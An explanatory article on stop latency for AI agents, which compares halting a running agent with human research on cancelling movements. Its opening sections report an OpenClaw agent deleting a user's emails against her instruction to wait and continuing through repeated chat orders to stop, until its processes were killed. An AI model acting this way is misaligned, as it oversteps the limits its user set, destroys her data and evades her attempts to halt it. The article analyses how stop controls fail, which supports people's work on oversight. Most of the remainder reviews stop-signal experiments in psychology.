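# How late an overseer can still halt an AI agent's action

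## What has to happen for a stop to arrive in time?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out actions based on the model's output, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. An overseer is whoever or whatever can stop the agent: the person who set the task, a team on call, or an automated monitor that watches the agent's activity. Stopping an agent takes time, and so does the action itself. Many actions include a step after which nobody can reverse them. An order to stop prevents such an action only if it takes effect before that step.

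An accident with an email inbox shows what a timely stop requires. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta, set OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to work on her email. According to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026), she had told it to check the inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until she said so. This had worked well on a small practice inbox, but on the real one the agent started deleting emails.

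At 6:00 p.m. the Meta AI director asked the OpenClaw agent what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals. Commands kept appearing between her messages, including one with a comment about trashing everything in the inbox from before February 15 that was not already on a keep list. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". An entry in an international database of AI incidents, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but an AI system wrote the summary that gives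 this figure.

### From the model's output to the deleted message

A language model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions and the conversation so far and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a piece of software. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model answers without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the same loop of planning, acting and observing, and treats the model, the harness, the tools and the surrounding environment each as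 a possible point of oversight.

So the model never deletes anything. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions harness builders have to make, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), concludes that because the program executing these requests is conventional software, revoking a credential or severing a connection will stop the program whatever the model produces.

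The action on the mailbox goes through roughly these steps. The model generates the text of a command. The harness reads the command, checks whether it needs approval (if the harness has such a check), and starts it. The command launches a mail program on the Mac mini, and the program sends a request to Gmail's servers. The servers carry out the request and return a reply. The harness adds the reply to the prompt, and the next round begins.

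Yue's instruction to wait was part of that prompt. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, as Bolin explains. This is called compaction. Yue's large inbox triggered it, and by her account the instruction dropped out. Joshi says a harness should guard against this by reloading rules from their source after a summary, but that can't restore a rule that someone typed only into the conversation.

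### The order to stop

The owner has to notice that something is wrong, decide that it warrants a stop, and get the order to a system that can carry it out. That system then has to halt the process. Stop latency is the time from the first sign of trouble until the stop takes effect, which is the sum of the times taken by detection, decision, transmission and halting.

Yue's evening fits this breakdown fairly well. By 6:00 she had noticed something, and by 6:01 she had decided. She then sent the order as a chat message, an in-band halt that works only if the agent reads it and complies, but the agent kept issuing commands. The harness may have held her messages until the turn was over, or the model may have received them and carried on; the screenshots fit either explanation. (*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether a running agent obeys such a message.)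 An order sent through the operating system finally worked. About three minutes passed between her first question and her last message, not counting her run to the computer.

Any one of the links can account for nearly all of the delay. Perez recounts an accident at a subway station in Massachusetts, also in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The button itself would have added almost no delay. With trains, the slow link is braking. A driver may react at once, but physics determines how long the train takes to stop, and no rule can shorten that time.

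### Where the two chains meet

An action in software has a commit point, the step after which halting the agent no longer prevents the effect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six agent frameworks, which are libraries that developers use to build agents. Khan places the commit point where the tool can no longer undo the effect on its own, for instance when it hands off an email for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment.

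When an agent is working in a mailbox, whether a stop can arrive in time depends largely on which request the agent sends. One Gmail request lets a program permanently delete a message. Google's *Method* page for this request describes the deletion as immediate, warns that it "cannot be undone" and recommends moving the message to the trash instead. Once Gmail has accepted the request, the message will disappear even if the owner unplugs her computer. The action has entered its ballistic stage, the final part, which runs to completion regardless of any stop signal.

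Whether a stop arrives in time also depends on what it halts. Killing every process on the host, as Yue did, also kills a mail program that has not yet sent its request. A weaker stop may end only the exchange between harness and model and let a command that has already started run to completion. The commit point then comes earlier, when the harness starts the command.

The point of no return is the latest moment at which a stop signal can still prevent the action. It lies ahead of the commit point by as much time as the rest of the stopping chain needs. For an owner who already has her finger on the key, that is only transmission and halting. For an owner who has yet to notice anything, it is the whole stop latency. Write *s* for the moment of the first sign, *L* for the stop latency and *c* for the moment of commitment. The stop prevents the action only if

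*s* + *L* < *c*

which means that the first sign has to appear earlier than *c* − *L*. Put plainly, a stop works only if its chain finishes before the action's chain does. Perez has the same race in mind in warning that, as agents cause faster and more physical harms, a stop command that comes seconds late may find the harm already done.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a delete command appears on the owner's screen, Gmail accepts the request 1.5 seconds later, and the owner needs ten seconds to notice, decide and kill the process. Her stop comes 8.5 seconds too late. To save that message, she would have needed a warning before the model wrote the command. But the agent is working through a whole inbox, and each message has its own commit point. If the agent deletes one message every five seconds, she has lost two by the time her stop takes effect, but the stop saves the rest.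 A stop that is too late for one action can still prevent later ones, and the stop latency then determines how much is lost.

A late stop can still save some messages only if the agent deletes them one at a time. Gmail also accepts a batch request. According to Google's *Method* page, a program only has to supply a list of message identifiers, so one tool call can cover three hundred messages. In the example above, all three hundred would be past saving after a second and a half, well before the owner's stop at ten seconds.

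### Three things that "stopping" can mean

Someone who reports having stopped an agent may mean that the agent no longer runs, that the action it had begun was not completed, or that the action's effects have been undone. These often happen together in everyday machinery, but in software one can easily happen without the others.

Of the three kinds of stopping, halting the agent guarantees the least. Joshi's core requirement for a stop is only that no new tool run or model request follow it, and even so, Joshi's own harness failed at least part of the checklist item on stopping. The requirement doesn't cover work already under way, so a command that has already started may continue and complete its side effect after the stop. Khan found this fault in agent frameworks, where a cancelled run could still take effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. If that effect is the permanent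 deletion of a message, the owner cannot get the message back. Only the first kind of stopping has succeeded, though her screen may well show the deletion as cancelled.

An overseer can prevent an action without halting the agent. Some harnesses have a pre-execution gate, a check that holds a tool call until a person or a program approves it. The owner can block one message while the agent carries on with the rest of the inbox. But her refusal has to take effect before the action commits. As Khan points out, rejecting an email the system has already delivered changes nothing.

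Reversing an action has its own deadline, which can be long. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, the owner can restore a message from the trash for 30 days, after which it is gone. A program can also restore it with a separate request, described on Google's *Method* page for untrashing. If the commands in Yue's mailbox only trashed the messages, as a comment in one of them indicated, she was minutes too late to prevent the deletions but still had a month to reverse them. She would still have had to halt the agent first, since an agent still clearing out old mail could trash the restored messages again.

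Some effects can't be reversed the way deleted mail can be restored from a trash folder. If the agent had sent mail in Yue's name instead of deleting it, she could have followed up with a correction or an apology, but the recipients would still have read the first message. A later action that offsets an effect nobody can undo is called compensation.

### Why human movement comes into it

People face the same problem when they try to stop their own movements. Someone has begun to press a key or swing at a ball when a signal to hold back appears, and they either stop in time or don't. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured this for decades in controlled experiments with very large numbers of trials, whereas the evidence on stopping AI agents is only a few years old and includes many accidents like Yue's. A successful stop leaves no movement to time, so researchers treated the outcome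 as a race between a process that produces the movement and one that cancels it. They then worked out the speed of the cancelling process from how often people failed to stop.

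## How late can a person cancel a movement after a stop signal?

In the stop-signal task, a volunteer sees an arrow on a screen and presses the left or right key to match its direction, as fast as she can. On a minority of trials, a stop signal, such as a tone or a change of colour, follows the arrow, and she must try not to press. The time between the arrow and the stop signal is the stop-signal delay (SSD). She nearly always manages to stop when the delay is short, and nearly always presses when it is long.

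Most experiments set the delay with a tracking procedure. The computer might begin at 250 ms. Each time the volunteer stops, it lengthens the next delay by 50 ms, which makes stopping harder. Each time she fails, it shortens the next delay by 50 ms. Because the steps up and down are the same size, after enough stop trials the delay hovers around the value at which she stops half the time.

A participant could spoil the measurement by waiting to see whether a stop signal comes before she presses. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends putting the signal on only 25% of trials and telling people not to wait for it. Experimenters can also warn adults that they will fail to stop on about half of the trials with a signal, and that the signal will come later if they slow down.

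### A race between two processes

Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the ability to inhibit thought and action*, gave the race between moving and cancelling its mathematical form. The arrow starts a go process, which ends in the press, and the stop signal starts a stop process. If the go process finishes first, the press happens. The time the stop process needs is the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). Counting from the arrow, the stop process finishes at SSD + SSRT, so a press escapes when

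go time < SSD + SSRT

This is the same comparison as for the owner of the mailbox. The SSD gives the moment of the first sign, the SSRT is the stop latency, and the go time is the moment of commitment. (Using the formula for software would require someone to measure those times there.)

Go times vary from trial to trial. Suppose for the moment that the SSRT does not, and write *F*(*t*) for the share of go times shorter than *t*. The chance that a press escapes is then

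P(respond | signal) = *F*(SSD + SSRT)

Researchers know everything in this equation except the SSRT. They get the go times from trials without a stop signal, set the SSD themselves, and count how often the volunteer presses when she should have stopped. Suppose her median go time is 410 ms, she presses on half the stop trials, and the mean SSD is 190 ms. Because she fails to stop half the time, the stop process must finish at her median go time, 410 ms after the arrow. It began at 190 ms, so her SSRT is 220 ms. A signal that comes less than 220 ms before she is due to press is too late to stop her.

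Psychologists call this calculation the integration method. It also works when a volunteer presses on more or fewer than half of the stop trials. In an example from Verbruggen and colleagues, a volunteer has completed 200 go trials and pressed on 45% of stop trials. The researcher sorts the go times from fastest to slowest, takes the 90th (45% of 200), and subtracts the mean SSD. Go trials on which the volunteer didn't press count as the slowest possible response. Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating an SSRT for anyone who presses on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials, because the estimate becomes unreliable.

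The table shows how the odds change with the delay, assuming that the same volunteer's go times follow a bell curve centred on 410 ms, with a standard deviation of 80 ms, and that her SSRT is always 220 ms. Real go times have a longer tail on the slow side, but the pattern is similar.

| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes | Presses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 270 ms | 4% |
| 100 ms | 320 ms | 13% |
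| 150 ms | 370 ms | 31% |
| 190 ms | 410 ms | 50% |
| 250 ms | 470 ms | 77% |
| 300 ms | 520 ms | 92% |
| 350 ms | 570 ms | 98% |

On any single trial, she can cancel the press only if the stop signal comes more than 220 ms before it. But nobody knows in advance when the press will come, so across many trials the chance of failure rises gradually with the delay. If her go times varied half as much, the share of escaped presses would rise more steeply, from 16% at a delay of 150 ms to 93% at 250 ms, instead of from 31% to 77%.

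A person can also fail more often without being slower to stop. A second volunteer might have the same SSRT of 220 ms but typically press at 360 ms. At a delay of 190 ms, she would fail to stop 73% of her presses, compared with 50% for the first volunteer, only because she presses sooner. For this reason, Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018) warn in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* against taking a higher failure rate as evidence of a weaker ability to stop.

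The SSRT also varies from trial to trial. A person fails to stop a press when the go time minus the SSRT is less than the SSD, so the curve of failures against SSD shows how that difference is distributed across trials. The mean difference is the mean go time minus the mean SSRT. If the two times are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances, which makes the curve flatter than it would be if only the go time varied.

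A popular shortcut, based on the formula for the mean, is to subtract the mean SSD from the mean go time, but a few very slow presses can inflate the result. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* (Jana, Hannah and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean go time of 470 ms and a mean SSD of 237 ms in its first experiment. The shortcut would give 233 ms, while the paper's estimate was 216 ms.

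According to Jana and colleagues, healthy adults typically have a stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) of 200 to 250 ms. This covers everything from noticing the signal to holding back the finger, so it corresponds to an overseer's whole stop latency, not just the halting step. The volunteers know that a signal may come and what it will look like, and in the standard task it always means stop. An overseer who expects no trouble and has to judge whether a command is wrong will need longer.

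Some movements happen so soon after the cue that there is little time to cancel them. *Has stopping stopped making sense?* (Weber, Kemp and Hinder, 2026), a review of research on cancelling actions, notes that young adults with only one key to press respond in about 200 to 230 ms. Even a stop signal that follows the cue almost at once can come too late. People cope by delaying their presses, which is one reason researchers prefer a task with two keys.

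### The muscles begin to stop sooner

A keypress starts in the muscles before the key goes down. Researchers can track this with electromyography, which records a muscle's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the skin. In many trials that count as successful stops, the muscle that presses the key shows a small burst of activity, which means the movement started but stopped before the key went down.

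Jana and colleagues recorded from two hand muscles in ten volunteers whose SSRT averaged 216 ms. They found such partial bursts on 53% of successful stops, and the bursts were about half the size of those in completed presses. On average, the partial bursts began to shrink 152 ms after the stop signal, well short of the SSRT. When they repeated the experiment with 32 new volunteers, partial bursts appeared on 49% of successful stops and began to shrink after 146 ms, against an SSRT of 204 ms.

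The small bursts were larger when the stop signal came later, as one would expect if the muscle had longer to build up activity before the stop reached it. If the bursts had been weak presses that would have failed even without the signal, their size should not have depended on when it came.

Other laboratories have found similar times. Raud, Thunberg and colleagues (2022), in *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping*, recorded thumb muscle activity in 46 young adults. The activity began to fall 165 ms after the stop signal, and the SSRT was 199 ms. Weber and colleagues give about 160 ms as the typical figure for healthy young adults.

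The SSRT is longer because it refers to the keypress, while the electrodes detect the muscle activity that precedes it. Once the muscle has produced enough force, the movement enters its ballistic stage, and the finger will push the key down even if the activity then dies away. Suppose muscle activity begins to fall 150 ms after a stop signal. A press due at 170 ms still happens because the muscle has already produced most of the force needed, but a press due at 250 ms is cancelled. The SSRT is the time from the signal to the cutoff between these two cases, perhaps 210 ms.

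Jana and colleagues tested this explanation by recalculating the SSRT from the start of muscle activity instead of the keypress, counting every partial burst as a failed stop. Across both experiments, this gave 157 ms, compared with 207 ms from the keypresses. The new figure did not differ significantly from the 147 ms at which the bursts began to shrink. From simulations, they estimated that the ballistic stage lasts roughly 35 ms or more. They cite estimates of about 15 ms for monkeys' eye movements and 50 ms for people's reaching movements. The basic race model leaves this stage out, which Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan call unrealistic but minor, because the stage is short and comes very late.

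The time between the start of muscle activity and the keypress depends partly on the equipment. Raud and colleagues found a gap of 57 ms in their own experiment, but 118 ms in data they reanalysed from Jana's group. A longer gap leaves more time to cancel the press after muscle activity starts, which probably helps to explain why they found partial bursts of muscle activity on about 60% of successful stops in the data from Jana's group and on only 23% in their own.

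In further groups of volunteers, Jana and colleagues recorded bursts of rhythmic activity over the right frontal part of the scalp about 120 ms after the stop signal. They also applied magnetic pulses over the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, and measured the twitches the pulses produced in the forearm. From 140 ms the twitches were weaker, even though the task did not use the forearm muscle. Activity in the muscles the task did use began to fall at about 160 ms, and the SSRT was about 220 ms. The frontal activity therefore appeared more than halfway through the SSRT.

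Muscle recordings give a time for each trial and do not depend on the race model, but they give no time for successful stops in which the movement never reached the muscle. Weber and colleagues say it is unclear whether leaving these trials out distorts the average. They also report that neither measure is very stable when the same people return for another session. A group average is therefore a better guide than one person's score.

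### Stopping a movement that has already begun

A reach with the whole arm leaves time to stop halfway, unlike a keypress, which is over almost as soon as it starts. Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025), in *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, had 20 people move a cursor from a small square to a target by moving their arm about 10 cm. The tracking procedure counted a stop as successful only if the cursor stayed in the square. By that standard, people failed to stop about half the time, and the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) was 264 ms.

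People could still interrupt the movement after the cursor had left the square. The cursor's speed peaked 272 ms after the stop signal and then fell. An ordinary movement from the square to the target took about 400 ms, so people usually had time to break it off. Only 2.8% of stop trials ended with an uninterrupted movement to the target. A stop signal can therefore come later if the aim is to keep the cursor off the target than if the aim is to keep it in the square.

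Stopping an arm in motion required both cutting off the original command and braking with a muscle at the back of the shoulder, which became active about 195 ms after the stop signal. A finger pressing a key needs much less braking because it moves only a short distance.

These experiments all concern movements made in response to a cue. People also start movements when they feel like it. To find the last moment at which people can cancel such movements, one group of researchers had volunteers compete against a computer that read their brain activity.

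### When a signal starts no stop

The race model assumes that every stop signal starts a stop process. Sometimes none starts, because the volunteer's attention has lapsed or she doesn't take in what the signal means, and the press goes ahead. This is called a trigger failure. It differs from slow stopping because an earlier signal gives a slow stop process more time but doesn't help if the process never starts.

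Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, added these trials to the model. If *p* is the probability of a trigger failure, and the SSRT is again constant, the chance that a press escapes becomes

P(respond | signal) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *F*(SSD + SSRT)

The chance of failing to stop cannot fall below the trigger-failure rate, *p*, however early the signal comes. If *p* is 15%, the curve levels off at about 15% instead of zero.

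Ignoring trigger failures makes people look slower to stop than they are. Suppose the volunteer from the table, whose true SSRT is 220 ms, has 10% of stop signals fail to trigger her stopping process. Tracking still settles where she fails to stop on half of all stop trials, but the signal now comes at about 179 ms instead of 190 ms. Subtracting 179 ms from her median go time of 410 ms gives an estimated SSRT of 231 ms. If 20% of signals fail to trigger stopping, the estimate rises to about 245 ms.

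Matzke, Love and Heathcote separate the two problems by estimating *p* together with the whole distribution of SSRTs. They assume that go times and SSRTs each follow a bell curve with an added tail of slow responses, and they find the values that best fit both the stops and the escaped presses. In simulations with 12,500 stop trials and known SSRTs, the method recovered the SSRTs accurately, while the standard calculations overestimated them. Ordinary experiments have far fewer trials, so the estimates are less certain.

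Estimates of how often trigger failures happen vary widely. Raud and colleagues' volunteers averaged 1.3% and Jana and colleagues' averaged 4%. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop*, which measured trigger failures from arm movements, found them on about 1% of stop trials and cites a range of 4% to 18% for keypress tasks. In *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway recruitment*, individual participants ranged from 2.5% to 45%, and those with more trigger failures tended to have longer SSRTs.

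The distinction has changed how researchers interpret some illnesses. People with schizophrenia have longer estimated SSRTs than healthy volunteers, which many took as a sign that they were worse at suppressing movements. *Failures of cognitive control or attention?* attributes the difference partly to trigger failures and partly to a later start of the stop process. If this is right, people with schizophrenia have trouble attending to the signal, but suppression works normally once it begins.

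### When the signal also affects the press

To estimate the SSRT, researchers use go times from trials without a stop signal in place of those on stop trials. This is valid only if the signal doesn't change the go process, an assumption called context independence. The model also assumes stochastic independence, meaning that the speeds of the go and stop processes on any given trial are unrelated.

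A simple check is whether presses on failed stop trials are faster on average than ordinary presses, as they should be if only the faster ones escape the stop signal. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* applies this check to a study of 8,464 children. Their presses averaged 456 ms on failed stops and 543 ms on ordinary trials, as expected. But 524 of the children, about 6%, were slower on failed stops, so the signal had probably slowed their presses as well as competing with them. The check detects such slowing only when it is severe.

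The problem goes well beyond one group of children. Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, found strong departures from the model at short delays, with both tones and visual signals and with both hand and eye movements. The departures were largest when people had to stop selectively. An earlier poster, Bissett, Poldrack and Logan's *Systematic Violations of Independence in Models of Response Inhibition* (2019), used 820,440 trials from 614 people and reported that allowing for the departures changed published conclusions. Logan, one of the two psychologists who developed the race model, is an author of both. One likely cause is that a signal coming straight after the arrow interferes with the processing of the arrow.

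Not every experiment has this problem. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* reports four checks, including one from Bissett's group, that found no violation of context independence. It suggests that its task may have been easier, since people only had to press the key that matched an arrow. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task*, volunteers compared numbers, and the model's assumption also held better when the comparison was easy. The type of task matters too. In *Comparing anticipatory and stop-signal response inhibition*, every participant passed the check in the standard task, but only 20% of them passed it in a task where they had to time a press to a moving bar.

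Verbruggen and colleagues recommend that researchers run the check for each participant and report no SSRT for anyone who fails it. This protects against the worst errors but can miss milder ones.

The violations have only a limited effect on estimates of how late a person can stop. They are worst at short delays, when the signal comes early and most stops succeed, while the limit depends on late signals. The fall in muscle activity at around 150 to 160 ms also does not depend on the race model. However, the muscle recordings do confirm that going and stopping are not fully separate processes. Raud and colleagues found that muscle bursts on failed stops were somewhat smaller than on ordinary trials, which suggests that the stop had begun to weaken presses it came too late to prevent.

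### One stage or two?

Researchers also disagree about what happens in the brain after a stop signal. The "pause-then-cancel" account holds that any unexpected event triggers a brief, automatic suppression of movement throughout the body, and that a slower process then cancels the particular movement if the situation requires it. The alternative is that the body-wide suppression cancels the movement by itself. The difference matters for timing because a pause would hold the finger back while the person was still working out whether the signal meant stop.

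The idea of two stages came from studies of rats. Neurons in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps restrain movement, responded within about 15 ms of a stop cue, long before the rats stopped. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that in humans and monkeys this structure becomes active much closer to the moment of stopping.

Evidence from people comes largely from tasks with an added "ignore" signal, which resembles a stop signal but means the volunteer should carry on. Weber and colleagues describe a brain-stimulation experiment in which stop and ignore signals suppressed movement to a similar degree for about 200 ms. The suppression then lifted on ignore trials but continued on stop trials. This looks like a pause followed by a decision, but it could also arise if volunteers who know they may have to stop begin stopping at every unusual signal, then start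 again once they recognise it as harmless. Weber and colleagues note that ignore signals cause fewer interrupted muscle bursts and shorter delays when stopping is not part of the task.

Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues reanalysed keypress data from 17 of Jana's volunteers to find when muscle activity ends, since earlier work had mostly timed when it starts to fall. Activity began to fall 155 ms after the stop signal and was gone by 201 ms, about 17 ms before the SSRT of 217 ms. Commands take about 23 ms to travel from the brain to the hand, so the brain must have stopped sending them at around 177 ms. In the same people, the body-wide suppression lasted until at least 180 ms. Muscle activity has usually ended by around the SSRT, when the brain wave that some researchers link to the cancel stage appears.

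The gap was wider in the reaching experiment. On trials where the cursor never left the square, activity in the shoulder muscle that drives the reach ended 168 ms after the stop signal, nearly 100 ms before the SSRT. When the arm was already moving, the body-wide suppression ended in time for the braking muscle to work.

The keypress result is less clear-cut than the averages suggest, because muscle activity ended before the SSRT on only 64% of successful stops with a burst. The exceptions may be partly because the SSRT is one number per person, while the muscle times vary from trial to trial.

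Experiments on stopping only part of a movement also favour a single stop process. In *Proactive cues facilitate faster action reprogramming, but not stopping* (2023), Salomoni, Gronau and colleagues had 37 adults press two keys at once, one with each hand. On some trials a signal meant they had to hold back one hand and still press with the other. The other hand pressed 68 to 97 ms later than in an ordinary two-handed press. Salomoni and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which the signal stops both hands and at the same moment starts a new one-handed press. A hint about which hand might have to stop shortened the delay but barely changed how soon muscle activity began to fall (122 ms with the hint, 130 ms without).

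Supporters of the two-stage account have since revised it to "pause-then-retune", in which the second stage can adjust the movement plan in several ways, including cancelling it. Weber and colleagues point out that the pause itself could then stop the movement. The revised account is easier to reconcile with the muscle recordings, but it also differs much less from the single-stage view.

Brain imaging still gives the two-stage account some support. *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* (Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues, 2026) compared stop and ignore trials using light sensors on the scalp that track oxygen in the blood. The pre-supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movements, was more active when people successfully stopped than when they ignored a signal. The inferior frontal gyrus, which the two-stage account links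 to the pause, showed no difference. This fits a split between a general reaction to surprise and a specific act of cancelling. But the blood signal takes seconds to develop, so it cannot show which area acted first within a fifth of a second, or whether the later one acted before muscle activity had stopped.

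## Is there a fixed point of no return before a movement?

When a cue starts a movement, the experimenter can time the stop signal from the cue. When a person moves whenever she likes, there is no cue, and a stop signal shown at random will mostly come when she isn't about to move. To show the signal just before she moves, the experimenter needs a warning that the movement is coming.

The readiness potential is a slow change in electrical activity over the brain's motor areas that can begin more than a second before an uncued movement. It was long an open question whether the movement had to follow once this change had begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) also describes the possibility that the person could still cancel the movement, perhaps only up to some later moment. Several members of this Berlin group helped test this in an experiment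 reported in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2016), which used the readiness potential itself to trigger the stop signal.

### A duel with a computer

Ten volunteers each played a game against a computer. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, once about two seconds had passed, a player could press a button on the floor with her foot whenever she wanted. Pressing it while a light on the screen was green won a point, and pressing it after the light had turned red lost one. Electrodes on her scalp recorded brain activity, and electrodes on her calf detected the first muscle activity, which the researchers took as the start of the movement.

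In the first stage of the experiment, the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers used the brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise a coming press. In the second and third stages, the program analysed the player's brain activity as it happened and turned the light red when it detected that she was about to move.

Each trial could end in four ways. The table gives the approximate shares that Blankertz and colleagues report. For the last row, they say only that the share was similar in all three stages, so the figure shown is 100% minus the other rows.

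| How the trial ended | Light turned red at random | Light turned red by the program |
|---|---|---|
| She pressed while the light was green | two thirds | one third |
| She pressed after it turned red | very few | 20% |
| She began to move after it turned red but broke off before the press | very few | 15% |
| The light turned red and she did not move | one third | one third |

The researchers then compared when the light turned red with when muscle activity began. When players pressed despite the light, it had nearly always turned red after the calf muscle was already active. When they started to move but stopped, the light had turned red sooner, but no more than about 200 ms before the muscle became active. When it turned red earlier than that, players hardly ever moved. The readiness potential begins more than a second before movement, so players could evidently still hold back for most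 of the time it was building up.

The 200 ms applies to keeping the leg completely still. A later warning could still keep the foot off the button, because the foot needed time to get there. A red light in the 200 ms before muscle activity typically came too late to prevent the movement from starting but soon enough to prevent the press, which was all that counted in the game. The change from presses that players could abort to presses they could not was gradual.

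### Movements that never happened

The trials with a red light and no movement are the hardest to interpret. The player may have cancelled a press she was preparing, or the program may have raised a false alarm. Either way there was no muscle activity, so the researchers had no movement to time the light against.

To get around this, they included silent trials. On 40% of trials in the second and third stages, the program recorded when it detected a coming movement but left the light green and let the trial continue until the player pressed. With no red light to interfere, most detections came around the start of the movement, but many came more than 200 ms before it. The program must have made early detections at the same rate on the other 60% of trials. Almost no movements followed those detections, so the red light must have prevented them.

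Suppose, with invented numbers, that on 40 silent trials the detection came between 300 and 200 ms before the muscle became active. There should then have been about 60 such detections on the trials with a working light. If players moved on only three of them, the light prevented the other 57 or so movements.

This comparison can't show how far along those movements were, because a player who sees the light turn red before deciding to press has nothing to cancel. The researchers looked for a second sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms that occurs before and during movement and has a different source in the brain from the readiness potential. They found it on trials in which the program had turned the light red and the player had not moved, but not when the light had turned red at random. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that at least some of the players had been preparing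 to move and stopped.

The 200 ms figure is rough because the researchers pooled the trials of ten people and counted those trials in steps of 100 ms.

### An estimate from random beeps

A simpler method finds the limit without brain recordings and gives a lower figure. Matsuhashi and Hallett introduced it in 2008, and *Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) explains how it works. Volunteers make a simple hand movement whenever they feel like it, while beeps sound at random times. If they are intending to move when they hear a beep, they must hold back. Otherwise, they ignore the beep and carry on.

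The researcher notes how long before the next movement each beep came, counting only beeps that did not stop a movement. Many of these beeps come well before the movement, when the volunteer does not yet intend to move. Closer to the movement there is a gap, because volunteers who hear a beep at that stage hold back. Beeps reappear just before the movement, when volunteers can no longer hold back. Matsuhashi and Hallett took the end of the gap, about 130 ms before the movement, as the point of no return.

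The method takes around 300 trials per person. An earlier paper from Verbaarschot's group, *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, reports an experiment in which twelve people did the task. The point of no return came well after the readiness potential had begun, as in the game with the red light, and on average 1.92 seconds after people first became aware of an intention. However, the 16 people Verbaarschot and colleagues analysed moved roughly 300 ms sooner, on average, in sessions with beeps than in sessions without, although their brain activity before the movement looked the same.

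The 130 ms estimate comes from an experiment with a hand movement and a beep, and the 200 ms estimate from one with a foot movement and a light. These differences could explain the gap. People generally react faster to a sound than to a light, and nerve signals reach the hand sooner than the calf, so a person should need less time to stop a hand movement after a beep. If that time determines the point of no return, the limit should be closer to the movement in the first experiment, as the two estimates suggest.

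### How much of the 200 ms is stopping time?

A player needs time to see the red light and act on it, so even if she could interrupt the movement at any moment, the light would have to come that much earlier. The 200 ms therefore doesn't show that the last fifth of a second of the movement can't be interrupted.

The two explanations can be combined in one sum. Write *L* for the time from the stop signal until it affects the muscle, and *B* for the length of any ballistic stage before the muscle becomes active. The last useful stop signal then comes

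*L* + *B*

before the muscle activity starts. In the keypress experiments, activity in the hand muscles began to fall about 150 ms after the stop signal. If *L* is also about 150 ms in the game, only about 50 ms is left for *B*. It may be less, because the signal to stop has further to travel to the calf. Had the whole 200 ms been ballistic, the light would have had to turn red about 350 ms ahead.

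Even those 50 ms don't require a ballistic stage. Stopping takes longer on some trials than on others, and the 200 ms reflects the slow stops more than the average one because it marks the time before which stops almost never failed. Suppose that *L* follows a bell curve with a mean of 150 ms and a standard deviation of 30 ms, and that *B* is zero. A signal 200 ms before the muscle activity would then fail to prevent it on 5% of trials, a signal at 150 ms on half, and a signal at 100 ms on 95%. A researcher would see a limit near 200 ms, with failures rising gradually after it, even though the movement had no ballistic stage.

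Most, and possibly all, of the 200 ms is therefore the time a person needs to cancel the movement. On this account, someone who could cancel it 50 ms faster would have a point of no return 50 ms closer to the movement.

### Looking for a ballistic stage

Some evidence suggests that a movement has a short ballistic stage, during which it can no longer be stopped. Osman, Kornblum and Meyer (1986), in *The Point of No Return in Choice Reaction Time*, looked for this stage using a version of the stop-signal task. If a keypress is delayed by 30 ms before the ballistic stage, the stop process has 30 ms longer to work, so people stop the press more often. If the delay comes during the ballistic stage, the press still happens 30 ms later, but people stop it no more often than they would without the delay.

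Using this test, Osman and colleagues found that people could not inhibit some processes that occur just before the movement. Repeating the same pairing of stimulus and response affected these processes, but changing how the stimulus looked or what it meant did not. But the test relies on the race model, whose independence assumptions do not always hold.

Muscle recordings make it hard to argue that the ballistic stage begins before the muscle is active and lasts until the press. Ramawat, Marc and colleagues (2024), in *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, trace this evidence to an experiment published by De Jong and colleagues in 1990, which found bursts of muscle activity on trials in which people made no visible response. Raud and colleagues, among others, have since measured these partial bursts. Because the muscle can become active without a press following,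 the start of muscle activity cannot be the point of no return for the press.

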